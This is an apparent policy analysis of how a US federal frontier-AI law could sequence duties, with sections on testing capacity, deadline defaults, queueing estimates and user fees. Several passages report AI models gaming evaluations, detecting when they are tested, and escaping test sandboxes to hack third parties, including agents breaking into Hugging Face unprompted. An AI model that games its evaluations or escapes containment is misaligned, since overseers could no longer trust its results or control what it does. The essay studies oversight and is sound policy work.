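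OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published in June 2026, shows how easily a statute could skip these steps. OpenAI proposed that developers evaluate their models for severe risks, publish transparency reports, hire an outside auditor every year and report serious incidents. CAISI would test the most capable models before release, and federal agencies would stop using models that had not undergone a recognised evaluation. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) analysed each provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and concluded that the obligations form a sequence with unstated prerequisites. The audit duty, for instance, assumes a supply of qualified auditors, but very few exist, so a later provision asks CAISI to certify auditors and help fund them. CAISI would need standards for certifying them, and those standards would depend on measuring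 risks that researchers cannot yet measure reliably.

Khan slightly overstates how hidden the sequence is. OpenAI did write that CAISI's tests should become mandatory only once the centre has enough expertise and capacity. But it set no such condition for the annual audit or the ban on federal use, which depend on much of the same work.

Some duties need far less preparation. Khan considers transparency reports the readiest item in the blueprint because developers already publish them and both California's SB 53 and the European code specify what they should contain. Whistleblower protection can borrow its wording from financial laws such as Sarbanes-Oxley.

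| Duty | Test methods | Definitions | Access | Outside evaluators | Secure test site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | The developer's own | Companies and risks covered | None | None | None |
| Report serious incidents | None | What counts as an incident | None | None | None |
| Hire an outside auditor | Audit standards | What the auditor checks | Records, staff and some systems | Yes | For confidential records |
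| Submit to a government test before release | Yes | Models and risks covered | The model itself | Government staff or contractors | Yes |
| Stop federal use of unevaluated models | Yes | What counts as an evaluation | The model itself | Yes | Yes |

### Test methods

Evaluators have not agreed on which hacking or biology tasks to give a model, under what conditions, or what score should cause alarm. OpenAI also wants the law to cover loss of control over an AI system and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI, but neither risk has an accepted measure. OpenAI would have CAISI work out the measurements later, together with the developers. Khan objects that a duty to monitor something researchers cannot yet define binds nobody, and that whoever designs the benchmark effectively decides what counts as dangerous. Khan proposes that industry contribute, but that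 CAISI publish the methods, get them independently validated and make the final decisions.

Even the better-established tests become less useful as models improve. Many models now score so highly on routine hacking benchmarks that the results no longer separate them, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of one benchmark, built on serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. He would have to buy these on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and he would be bidding against hostile governments.

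That price matters because a legal threshold needs a lot of tasks. A law might, for example, cover any model that can solve half of a set of hacking tasks. If a model's true success rate is exactly one half, the standard error of its score on *n* independent tasks is √(0.25/*n*). On 100 tasks that is 5 percentage points, so the model would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, and chance would decide whether the law applied to it. Narrowing the range to 2 points either side takes about 2,400 tasks. If each task needed its own vulnerability at Canal's prices, the 100-task version would cost $5 million to $10 million and the 2,400-task version at least $120 million. This difficulty arises only for models near the threshold, and twenty tasks would be plenty for a model that nearly always succeeds.

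Extra tasks do not help if the model behaves differently when tested. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and notice when they are being evaluated. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes Selsam and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control. Mallen says it is very difficult to learn much from a test about behaviour outside its specific setting. He also thinks researchers have fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal, so he apparently sees some value in the tests.

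How good evaluation methods need to be depends on how the law uses the results. A duty to test and report can start with rough methods, since officials can take each score's uncertainty into account. A rule that bans release above a certain score needs much better methods, because an error could keep a harmless model off the market or allow the release of a dangerous one.

Companies would also need to know what the tests involve. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI, calls the June order's classified benchmark a good first step but wants the centre to publish a second, public set of evaluations alongside it. He answers the worry that publication would help attackers by noting that the cryptographic algorithms protecting federal systems are public. The analogy is only partly convincing, because a good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it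 works, whereas a developer can raise a model's score by training it on published test questions. CAISI could publish its methods and scoring rules but keep the questions secret.

### Definitions and thresholds

The European and Californian rules set their thresholds by the number of operations used to train a model. Officials can apply these thresholds without testing the model, but training operations are a poor guide to danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead defines frontier systems by capability, as those no more than a year behind the state of the art, because capability is more directly connected to risk. Under that definition, however, someone has to test a model to find out whether the law applies to it.

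A secret capability threshold like the June order's can work in a voluntary programme, where a developer asks whether its model qualifies. If evaluation were mandatory and developers faced fines, they would need either a published threshold or a binding answer on request.

OpenAI's blueprint has a worse gap because it never defines "severe risk", the term on which its evaluation, whistleblower and liability provisions all rely. An engineer could not tell before reporting a worrying test result whether the law would protect her.

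Khan warns that such definitions can take years, citing the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Congress passed it in 2022, after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks, to replace voluntary reporting with a legal duty. Operators of essential services will have to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The duty cannot start until CISA issues a regulation defining which organisations and incidents it covers.

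Under CISA's April 2024 proposal, an incident is "substantial" if it involves, for example, a substantial loss of confidentiality or a serious impact on safety. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) describes this test as a fact-based analysis, which a company would have to carry out within three days while repairing its systems. Industry objected to the scope, the cost and the overlap with other reporting rules. CISA missed its statutory deadline and then its own target of September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Khan's example therefore still stood in mid-November, though the National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

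Incident-reporting rules for frontier AI might take less time to develop. CISA estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026), whereas the United States has roughly five frontier developers. Congress could also copy the incident definitions already in force in California. But security staff have decades of experience with network intrusions and very little with "dangerous model behavior", another term in OpenAI's blueprint.

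CISA has meanwhile kept improving its voluntary system. On 9 November it released a more detailed reporting form that describes attacks using the standard terms in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, so that analysts can compare reports. An AI agency could likewise use voluntary reports to learn which definitions work before it fines anyone for misapplying them.

### Access to models

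Developers now decide which outsiders see an unreleased model, for how long and in how much depth. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, and few could examine a model's internal workings. Axios found that some evaluators have to share a single connection with a usage cap and reach the cap before they can finish a large test.

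Evaluators also have little time. Several have adopted a voluntary standard, AEF-1, which suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed that it had agreed with OpenAI on five business days for GPT-6 Astra, cut the scope of its work to fit, and then received four, NPR reported. Evaluators have little power to complain ("you have to stay on their good side," in Chan's words), since a developer can choose not to invite them back.

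A statute can fix much of the access problem directly, so limited access is a weak reason to delay one. The statute would have to specify which version of the model evaluators receive, whether its safeguards are on or off, how much they can use it, and the minimum time they get. Brundage and colleagues also recommend legal protection for good-faith testers who follow established practice, so that probing a system for weaknesses does not expose them to a lawsuit.

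Government testers also need access to the government's own classified information. Khan points out that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use it in model tests do not yet exist in usable form. A right of access to models would not entitle CAISI to another agency's intelligence.

### Qualified evaluators

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, told NPR that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Evaluators with the right expertise have often worked at the companies they assess, or have friends there.

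Brundage and colleagues describe a mature auditing profession, using "audit" broadly to cover both tests of models and checks on company practice. They rank audits on four levels by how far the reader has to trust the company. At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. They consider this the peak of current practice, and count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first examples. At the second level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more confidential material, takes less on trust and examines the company as a whole. The top two levels are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. An auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level, so nobody could provide that assurance if a statute required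 it today.

To expand the supply without lowering its quality, the paper proposes an accreditation programme with different grades and specialisms. It also proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This body could withdraw accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which would gain from a rule requiring audits. That is a reason to discount the paper's enthusiasm for private auditing, but hardly a reason to doubt its finding that the field cannot yet deliver the higher levels.

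Government capacity is also limited. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In June a House committee approved a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Khan calculates that a related draft bill implies about $100 million a year, and expects the limits at that level to be specialists' pay and classified computing, since testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training one.

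### Government staff or certified private assessors?

OpenAI wants CAISI to certify private assessors. The proposal resembles the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), under which accredited private companies check the security of cloud services and federal agencies then decide whether to use them. Khan argues that FedRAMP uses private assessors because there are too many services for the government to check. That reason mostly doesn't apply to frontier AI, which has about five developers. Government staff could start sooner than a new profession of private assessors, would not take money from the companies they assess, and could work close to classified data.

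The arithmetic supports Khan's position for now. If five developers each released four models a year, and a team needed 20 business days per model, as AEF-1 suggests, one team could test about 12 models a year and two teams per subject could cover all 20. But if developers also had to submit major updates and models for internal use, bringing the total to 100, each subject would need eight teams. Khan accepts that the volume could grow like this and that a mixed system might then make sense.

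Brundage and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They think most governments will struggle to hire and retain enough specialists or to keep up with new models, and they do not want one institution to control all AI oversight. They propose that private auditors do the work while the government sets minimum standards and punishes negligence. CAISI's recent history supports both concerns, since it has lost staff and its officials have begun reporting informally to the White House.

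Private assessors have their own conflicts of interest. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture for its first embedded evaluation partnership, although Accenture already had a business relationship to promote Anthropic's products to companies. NPR reported that METR takes no payment from AI developers but acknowledges that its free use of their products and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Brundage and colleagues cite the catastrophic frauds at Enron and Wirecard, which auditors failed to prevent, as warnings about auditors depending on a few large clients. Every AI auditor would be in that position because there are only five developers to serve.

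The two sides are partly arguing about different jobs. Khan's case is most persuasive for pre-release tests of hacking or weapons capability, which are few and draw on classified knowledge. Private auditors are better suited to checking a company's internal controls year-round, which takes more people and less classified knowledge. Federally funded research centres could help with the pre-release tests while the government recruits. The Federation of American Scientists notes that these centres already have defence contracts, technical staff and secure facilities. Its proposal for them follows FedRAMP's division of labour.

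### Secure places to test

A hacking test can cause harm. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their systems had hacked third parties during testing, as Taylor recounts. In some cases the testers had misconfigured the environment, so models meant to stay inside a closed network reached real systems outside it. In OpenAI's case, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. Anthropic temporarily halted external cyber evaluations, as it reported in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

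Well-funded companies ran these tests on their own models. A mandate would add tests, some of them at organisations with smaller security teams, and would put copies of unreleased models in more places, where spies or criminals might steal them. A test site therefore has to prevent the model from escaping as well as keep intruders out, and precautions against one do not necessarily help with the other. For example, a locked room with vetted staff protects the model from thieves but does not stop it from escaping through a network connection that someone forgot to close.

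Parts of such a system exist. CAISI's agreements allow classified testing, and the research centres have secure buildings. But Khan describes classified computing able to run frontier models as a substantial procurement and security project in itself. There is also no common containment standard for a regulator to inspect against. Chan told Axios that better isolation and monitoring would help, but he doubts that anyone can reliably contain a system much smarter than its builders.

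Secure testing differs from the other prerequisites because a mandate that starts without containment could compel a company to run an experiment that damages somebody else's network. Starting with crude methods or too few evaluators yields poor information. The statute should make approval of the test site a condition of any compulsory hacking test, and specify who pays if a model escapes during a test the government ordered. It should also provide a lawful way to suspend testing, because under a badly drafted mandate, a company that halted its evaluations after an accident, as Anthropic did, could be breaking the law.

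Containment before release also does not address earlier risks. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that a capable, misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, well before an official evaluator receives it. If he is right, the rules on secure testing should cover developers' own tests from the start, even if developers don't have to submit models to outside evaluators until later.

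### Does waiting for the prerequisites mean waiting forever?

Test methods will lag behind models as long as models keep improving, so a legislature that waits for complete methods will never act. Developers would also have some control over the delay, because evaluators learn by working on unreleased models and developers control access to those models. A company could restrict access and then cite the shortage of experienced evaluators as a reason to postpone the law.

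Supporters of an early mandate reply that demand has to come first, since few organisations will hire specialists for work that nobody is obliged to buy. Federal purchasing offers some precedent. Since 1995, NIST has run a programme to validate cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data, against a standard called FIPS 140. Taylor credits the programme with building the market for trustworthy modules and suggests that agencies start buying AI systems on similar terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators, and that only a legal mandate covering how extensive the evaluations should be would change this.

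The reply works well for evaluators and access, but less well for methods. Cryptographic laboratories had a written standard to test against. A law requiring every developer to buy an evaluation for loss of control would produce sellers, but it could not guarantee that their tests measured anything. Brundage and colleagues, who want the market to grow quickly, worry that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. Demand helps even less with containment, where an early mistake harms outsiders.

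A legislature could enact the duties together and let each begin when its own prerequisites exist, with a final date to stop the agency or the developers from stalling. A date alone is not enough, as CIRCIA showed when CISA missed its deadline and the duty didn't start. Congress could avoid that for incident reporting by writing an interim definition into the statute, perhaps California's, to apply until the agency finished its own. For compulsory hacking tests, if no approved site existed by the final date, developers could instead have to give the government a detailed report on their own tests until a site was approved.

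## What happens when the government evaluator runs out of time?

Under a voluntary agreement, a busy evaluator can shorten its tests or skip a model, and the developer can still release on schedule. If the law requires a government review before release, the developer has to wait until a team is free. The number of evaluators then limits how many models companies can release in a year, unless the law lets them go ahead without a finished review.

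The deadline default decides whether a developer may release a model when the evaluator hasn't finished in time. This rule can matter more than the duty to undergo testing. Even a law with heavy fines for refusing a test will secure few completed tests if the evaluator keeps missing its deadline and developers release their models anyway. Khan makes this point about OpenAI's blueprint, under which the mandate would bind only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed.

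### Four possible defaults

OpenAI's blueprint calls for a statutory deadline but doesn't propose a length. If CAISI missed the deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. CAISI could not block a model even after a full review, but the developer would then have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. If CAISI missed the deadline, the public would lose that information.

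This default protects a company that has done everything the law asks from losing months of sales because Congress underfunded an agency. It also prevents officials from stopping a model by leaving it in a queue, an aim Khan accepts as legitimate. Khan objects that the evaluation requirement lapses when CAISI is overloaded. The default also lets Congress weaken the mandate, without repealing it, by holding the budget flat. And a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could submit its model in a busy month or answer questions slowly. The law could prevent the slow answers by starting the clock only once the evaluator has working access and the documents it needs.

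Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. It would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, extendable once by another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. If the NSA hadn't finished by then, the developer could release the model. But a review finished on time would carry more weight than under OpenAI's plan, because deployment would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations, MeriTalk reports.

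The Act gives developers a latest date they can plan around, and lets the government hold back a model it has tested and found dangerous until the developer fixes the problems. The weakness is that the NSA loses this power if it needs even one day more than 60 to finish. It would therefore be tempted to issue hasty recommendations on day 59. The models most likely to avoid being held back would be those that take longest to understand, and some of these may be the most dangerous.

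Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic release, or funding that keeps pace with the number of reviews. An extension makes sense when a team has nearly finished, because a short delay then saves most of the value of its work. Khan doesn't specify how long the extension should last or what should happen when it ends. The American AI Security Act already includes an extension but still needs a rule for what happens on day 61. Officials may also come to treat the later date as the real deadline.

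A stricter law would keep the model off the market until the evaluator finished. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 comes closest to this among the proposals, since Khan describes it as letting the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail their tests. But a law could block models that fail without holding back models whose testing is unfinished, or the reverse.

The argument for a no-release default is that some harms are irreversible. As Khan notes, suing a developer after a biological attack does not undo the attack. The default would also give developers good reason to submit models early, cooperate with the evaluator and lobby Congress to fund it.

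If a model stays unreleased by default when the evaluator runs out of time, an agency could block it without finding anything wrong, and the developer would have no finding to challenge. Delay can also reduce safety if it keeps a model from people who would use it to repair vulnerable software. David Sacks, a White House adviser, has warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment and hinder innovation, whoever runs it (Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*).

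The administration's conduct in 2026 gives grounds for worrying about official discretion. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the administration blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models through export controls, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but according to Transformer the decision resulted from a struggle for influence among people close to the president. Under a no-release default, officials could block or delay a model by doing nothing. A right to ask a court to order a decision would limit this power, but it would also pull evaluators into litigation.

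The table applies each default to two models, one whose review needs 45 days and one whose review needs 75. It assumes a 30-day deadline and, for Khan's proposal, a 30-day extension.

| Default | Review needs 45 days | Review needs 75 days |
|---|---|---|
| Release without penalty (OpenAI) | Release on day 30, review unfinished | Release on day 30, review unfinished |
| Extension, then release (American AI Security Act) | Review finishes on day 45, and release depends on the NSA's recommendations | Release on day 60, review unfinished |
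| Time-limited extension (Khan) | Review finishes on day 45 | Unclear after day 60 |
| No release | Developer waits until day 45 | Developer waits until day 75 |

### How many reviews can a team finish?

How often the default matters depends on the number of review teams. Suppose five companies each submit six models a year, for a total of 30, and each review occupies one team for 30 calendar days. A team handles one model at a time, works every day of the year, and can review any model. These assumptions are invented, and the last two are optimistic, since staff take holidays and a hacking specialist can't fill in for a biologist.

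The 30 reviews need 900 team-days. Two teams supply 730, enough for about 24 reviews, so about six a year go unfinished. If models were released automatically when the time for review ran out, one in five would reach the public without a full review. If release had to wait for the review, the teams would eventually test every model, but after a year they would be 170 team-days behind. The two teams would need 85 days to clear that backlog, so a new model would wait nearly three months for its review to start. A year later the wait would be nearly six months.

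Three teams supply 1,095 team-days, which leaves 195 to spare. But if each review takes 60 days, the same 30 models need 1,800 team-days. Three teams could then finish only about 18 reviews, leaving 12 undone. Five teams would be needed to review all 30.

Reviews could well get longer. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the AP that checking only an agent's final answer can miss a serious mistake along the way, so evaluators have to examine every step (ABC News). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, describes evaluators reading through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn whether it really solved a problem or failed because the question was faulty. If teams spend a 30-day extension on testing, they can review only half as many models.

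Even three teams with time to spare will miss deadlines if models arrive together. Suppose six arrive in the same week, perhaps because companies are responding to a competitor's release. The teams start on three, and the other three reach their 30-day deadline before anyone has begun testing them.

Models that arrive at random will also sometimes arrive close together, when too few teams are free to review them. In 1917 the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out how often telephone calls find every line busy, and the same formula applies here. In the example, reviewing every model would keep *a* = 900/365, or about 2.47, teams busy on average. If three teams skip any model they cannot start at once, because they could not finish it by day 30, the share they skip is (*a*³/6) / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2 + *a*³/6), or about 28 per cent. That is eight models a year, even though three teams have enough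 time over the year to review them all. Two teams would miss 14 models a year, rather than the six expected from the yearly total alone, and four teams would still miss about four.

An extension helps much more here than it does with a permanent shortage. If each review still takes 30 days of work and the model spends the extra month waiting, most of the eight would get a full review. All three teams would be free at some point in that month, so a new model would miss the extended deadline only if at least three others were already waiting. With two teams, no extension can make up the missing 170 team-days.

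Under a no-release default, bunched submissions lead to waiting instead of missed reviews. Using standard queueing approximations, the average wait before a review starts is about 20 days with three teams and about three days with four. A legislature that wants short waits therefore has to pay for evaluators who sometimes have no model to review. The evaluators could use that time to write new tests.

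### CAISI's present capacity

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, from May 2026, gives the latest published count of CAISI's evaluations, which is more than 40. If the evaluations began with the 2024 agreements, that is about two a month. The announcement doesn't give the length of each evaluation or how many took place before a model's release, so it doesn't establish whether CAISI could complete 30 full reviews a year.

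Later progress is hard to follow because administration officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments. The centre's website, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the halt may not cover foreign models. The same page lists several other jobs that would compete with pre-release reviews for staff, including tracking international competition and looking for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems.

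CAISI received $10 million for fiscal year 2026, out of $55 million for NIST's AI work, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The centre had received the same amount in each of the two previous years, FedScoop reported in July (*CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). IFP puts the centre's total resources for 2026 at about $15 million, because it also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund to spend over two years.

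Published figures give only the relative sizes of the evaluators' staffs. Transformer reported that UK AISI had more than three times as many people as CAISI. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, so $15 million would pay for about 43 of them if CAISI spent it on nothing else.

By IFP's figures, three of the teams in the example would cost roughly $10.5 million a year if each had ten technical employees. IFP's allowances for further overheads, contracts and computing raise that to about $13.6 million, which is more than CAISI's whole annual appropriation. Four teams would cost about $18.2 million with the same allowances.

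| Source of the figure | Annual amount for CAISI |
|---|---|
| Appropriation, fiscal year 2026 | $10 million |
| H.R. 9363, the House bill to establish CAISI in law | $20 million |
| IFP's estimate for a limited centre | $26 million |
| President's request, fiscal year 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for a fully equipped centre | $84 million |
| Draft Great American AI Act, fiscal years 2027 to 2029 | $100 million |

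The $20 million in H.R. 9363 would pay for four review teams and almost nothing else. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks CAISI will need close to $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the exact figure. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that the draft act would authorise the larger sum. Authorisation only permits the spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

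CAISI would probably have the least time for reviews when a mandate began. IFP expects most of CAISI's early technical work to go into building tests, after which staff could run them. IFP also thinks the tests could last for many years before they needed major updates. That looks optimistic for hacking, where many benchmarks are already too easy for the models.

All these figures describe CAISI, so they are more relevant to OpenAI's proposal than to the American AI Security Act. The NSA has a far larger budget and its own classified facilities, but its size is weak evidence of how many people it could assign to testing models. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can't take over the work because they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

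### Reducing the number of full reviews

An evaluator could meet a deadline without adding teams by first giving every model a short screening test and reserving full reviews for those that show dangerous capabilities. If screening takes five days and half of the 30 models go on to a full review, the total falls from 900 team-days to 600, which two teams can supply. The evaluator should also put models whose developers plan to publish the weights early in the queue, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

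A five-day test may miss a capability that appears only after evaluators have spent weeks finding the right tools and instructions for the model. The evaluator could check its screening by giving a full review to a few models chosen at random from those that passed. In the example, three such reviews would add 90 team-days, keeping the total within two teams' capacity.

A law can also limit repeat testing. OpenAI's blueprint calls for clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation, and the American AI Security Act would require one after "substantial modifications". If 10 of the 30 submissions were minor updates that needed no review, the remaining 20 would take 600 team-days.

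A substantial change is hard to define because a developer can make a model much more capable without retraining it, for example by connecting it to new tools or giving it more time to work on each problem. A developer might also split a large change into several small ones, each below the threshold. To prevent this, the law should require each new version to be compared with the last one the government tested, rather than the last one released.

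Staged release makes delays in the review less harmful, because the developer can give the model to a limited group in the meantime while keeping it from the general public. OpenAI's blueprint would let companies share models with outside evaluators, researchers and testing partners before or during CAISI's review. A law could go further and allow access for hospitals or electricity companies that want to find weaknesses in their own systems. These organizations would benefit sooner, and evaluators would learn how the model behaves in real use.

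A staged release makes a no-release default easier to defend, since a late review would delay only the general release. But each new user raises the risk of a leak, and a model that attacks other computers could do so from a partner's network. Companies with early access would also gain an advantage over their competitors. To keep a staged release from gradually becoming a public one, the law would need to cap the number of users and require the developer to keep the model on servers where it can cut off access.

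### Paying for reviewers with fees

Developers could pay for the reviews. In the example, three teams cost $13.6 million a year, or about $450,000 for each of the 30 reviews. That is a small sum for a leading AI company, and the evaluator's income would rise with the number of models.

The best-known precedent is the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Before it, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often took more than two years to approve a new drug. The Act let the agency charge manufacturers application fees and yearly fees for products and factories so that it could hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA accepted performance goals, including a decision on 90 per cent of standard applications within 12 months by 1997. The decision could be an approval or a list of problems to fix. A drug whose review ran late still could not go on sale, so the FDA combined a target date with a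 no-release default.

The median approval time for a standard new drug application fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues concluded in a 2003 study in *Health Affairs* that approval times depended more on the size of the FDA's staff than on whether fees or taxes paid for it. Congress might therefore have achieved much the same result with an ordinary appropriation, if it had been willing to provide one.

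Critics argue that the fees made the FDA dependent on the companies it regulates. Fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of its work on human drugs. The programme expires every five years unless Congress renews it, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry. This gives manufacturers regular influence over how the FDA works, and a lapse would threaten its reviewers' jobs.

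The evidence that safety suffered is mixed. The audit agency found that safety problems led to the withdrawal of 3.10 per cent of the drugs approved in the eight years before the fees and 3.47 per cent of those approved in the eight years after. This small difference varied with the years compared. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to run into serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the study's data, and the study included few withdrawn drugs. If the finding is right, the deadlines were more to blame than the fees. It suggests that a deadline can make reviewers less careful even when the product isn't released automatically if they miss it.

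An AI evaluator could depend more on individual companies than the FDA does, because about five developers would pay nearly all the fees and losing one could cut its fee income by a fifth. Congress could reduce this risk by charging every covered developer a yearly fee set by a fixed formula, whether or not it submits a model and whatever the reviews find. Congress could also copy a safeguard from the drug law, which lets the FDA collect fees only if Congress maintains its own funding for the agency.

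Hiring reviewers with fee revenue also takes time, because people who can test models can easily earn more in the private sector, as Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July. If a law began charging fees on the day reviews became compulsory, the evaluator would have a backlog from the start. Collecting fees a year or two earlier would give it time to hire and train its teams, but companies would be paying for reviews they could not yet get.

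## In what order do current proposals introduce the duties?

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that states were moving ahead without one. The sequences in this section therefore come from bills, drafts and company proposals, any of which could change. OpenAI, Anthropic and the sponsors of the main House bill all want published safety frameworks, outside assessment and incident reports. They disagree about which duty should come first, what event should start it, and whether the government should be able to stop a release.

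### Ways to stage a mandate

A legislature can introduce the duties in stages, starting with disclosure, then adding outside evaluation, and finally the power to block a model's release. Disclosure needs little preparation, so it can start while evaluators are still hiring, and officials who have read a year or two of company reports will probably write better rules about testing. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill that takes only the first step. It would require companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. Legislators might stop there, because companies can argue that disclosure is working and that testing would add cost for little benefit. The public would then be left with documents that nobody independent has checked.

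Staging by developer size places the heaviest duties on the largest companies. This spares start-ups a cost they can't spread over much revenue, and it keeps the number of evaluations low while evaluators are scarce. It fails if a small company builds a dangerous model, and which companies count as small depends on the wording of the threshold. Anthropic's proposal would cover a laboratory that has spent $4 billion over three years and earned $20 million, because either high revenue or annual research spending above $1 billion is enough to qualify. The House bill would exempt the same laboratory from most duties, because it defines a "large" developer as one with both high spending and more than $50 million in revenue.

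Staging by risk domain starts with the dangers that evaluators already know how to test for, such as hacking and biological weapons. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, defended this approach in November. "We're not going to be able to boil the ocean on day one," he said, according to MeriTalk, but he thought Congress could act at once on national security and critical infrastructure. With this approach, evaluators don't have to certify things they cannot measure. But a risk left for later may cause harm before the rules cover it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face although nobody had told them to, and a review that tests only whether a model could help a human attacker might miss that kind of behaviour.

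A law can also make a duty binding on one date and allow fines only from a later one, as the European Union did for general-purpose models. This gives companies and regulators time to find ambiguous wording before anyone can be fined. With such a grace period, the argument over the wording of OpenAI's framework might have been settled before California could fine the company for breaking it. But a company that benefits from delay will treat the penalty date as the real start.

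Finally, a duty can start when a specified event occurs. Under a capability trigger, the duty starts when models reach a set level of ability. This avoids burdening harmless models, but somebody has to test models to know when they have reached that level. Under a capacity trigger, the duty starts when the evaluator can do the work. This prevents a backlog on the first day, but it gives whoever sets the evaluator's budget or declares it ready a good deal of control over whether and when the duty starts.

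### OpenAI: build the tester first

OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 contains two groups of duties. OpenAI would copy one group from state law: safety frameworks, annual audits, incident reports, security for model weights and whistleblower protections. OpenAI proposes no start date for these duties. They could probably start soon after enactment, because the leading developers must already comply with most of them in at least one state.

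The other group of proposals depends on CAISI, and OpenAI's sets out an explicit order. Congress would first give the centre a permanent legal basis and enough money. Its director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet official. CAISI would also be able to hire faster and at competitive pay, draw on staff and data from the national security agencies, and use classified computing. The law would require the most capable models to undergo CAISI's tests before release only once the centre had "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". CAISI would also write standards for private assessors and certify them, and developers above certain capability thresholds would have to undergo periodic assessments by those assessors. The assessments would give priority to checking for progress towards recursive self-improvement. CAISI would not gain the power to block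 releases at any stage.

OpenAI does not specify who would decide that CAISI is ready or how they would measure readiness, and it sets no deadline. If the decision belonged to the commerce secretary, a secretary who disliked the mandate could postpone it by doing nothing, and a court would hesitate to rule that an agency had enough expertise. CAISI's capacity would still limit the mandate after it started, since a developer could release its model without penalty whenever CAISI ran late. OpenAI also wants federal law to displace state laws on the same risks once the federal framework is in place, but does not make clear whether mandatory testing must have begun by then.

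This order suits OpenAI commercially. The company sells access to new models, and until the readiness condition was met, no federal testing rule could delay a release. Meanwhile, it would keep giving CAISI access by agreement, as it has since 2024. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using models that have not had a recognised evaluation, which would favour companies that already work with CAISI over competitors that don't.

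OpenAI is right that CAISI could not do the testing today, because its annual appropriation would not cover three modest review teams. The proposal's lack of a final date is clearer evidence of OpenAI's self-interest, since a company that wanted testing to start as soon as CAISI was ready would have little reason to leave one out.

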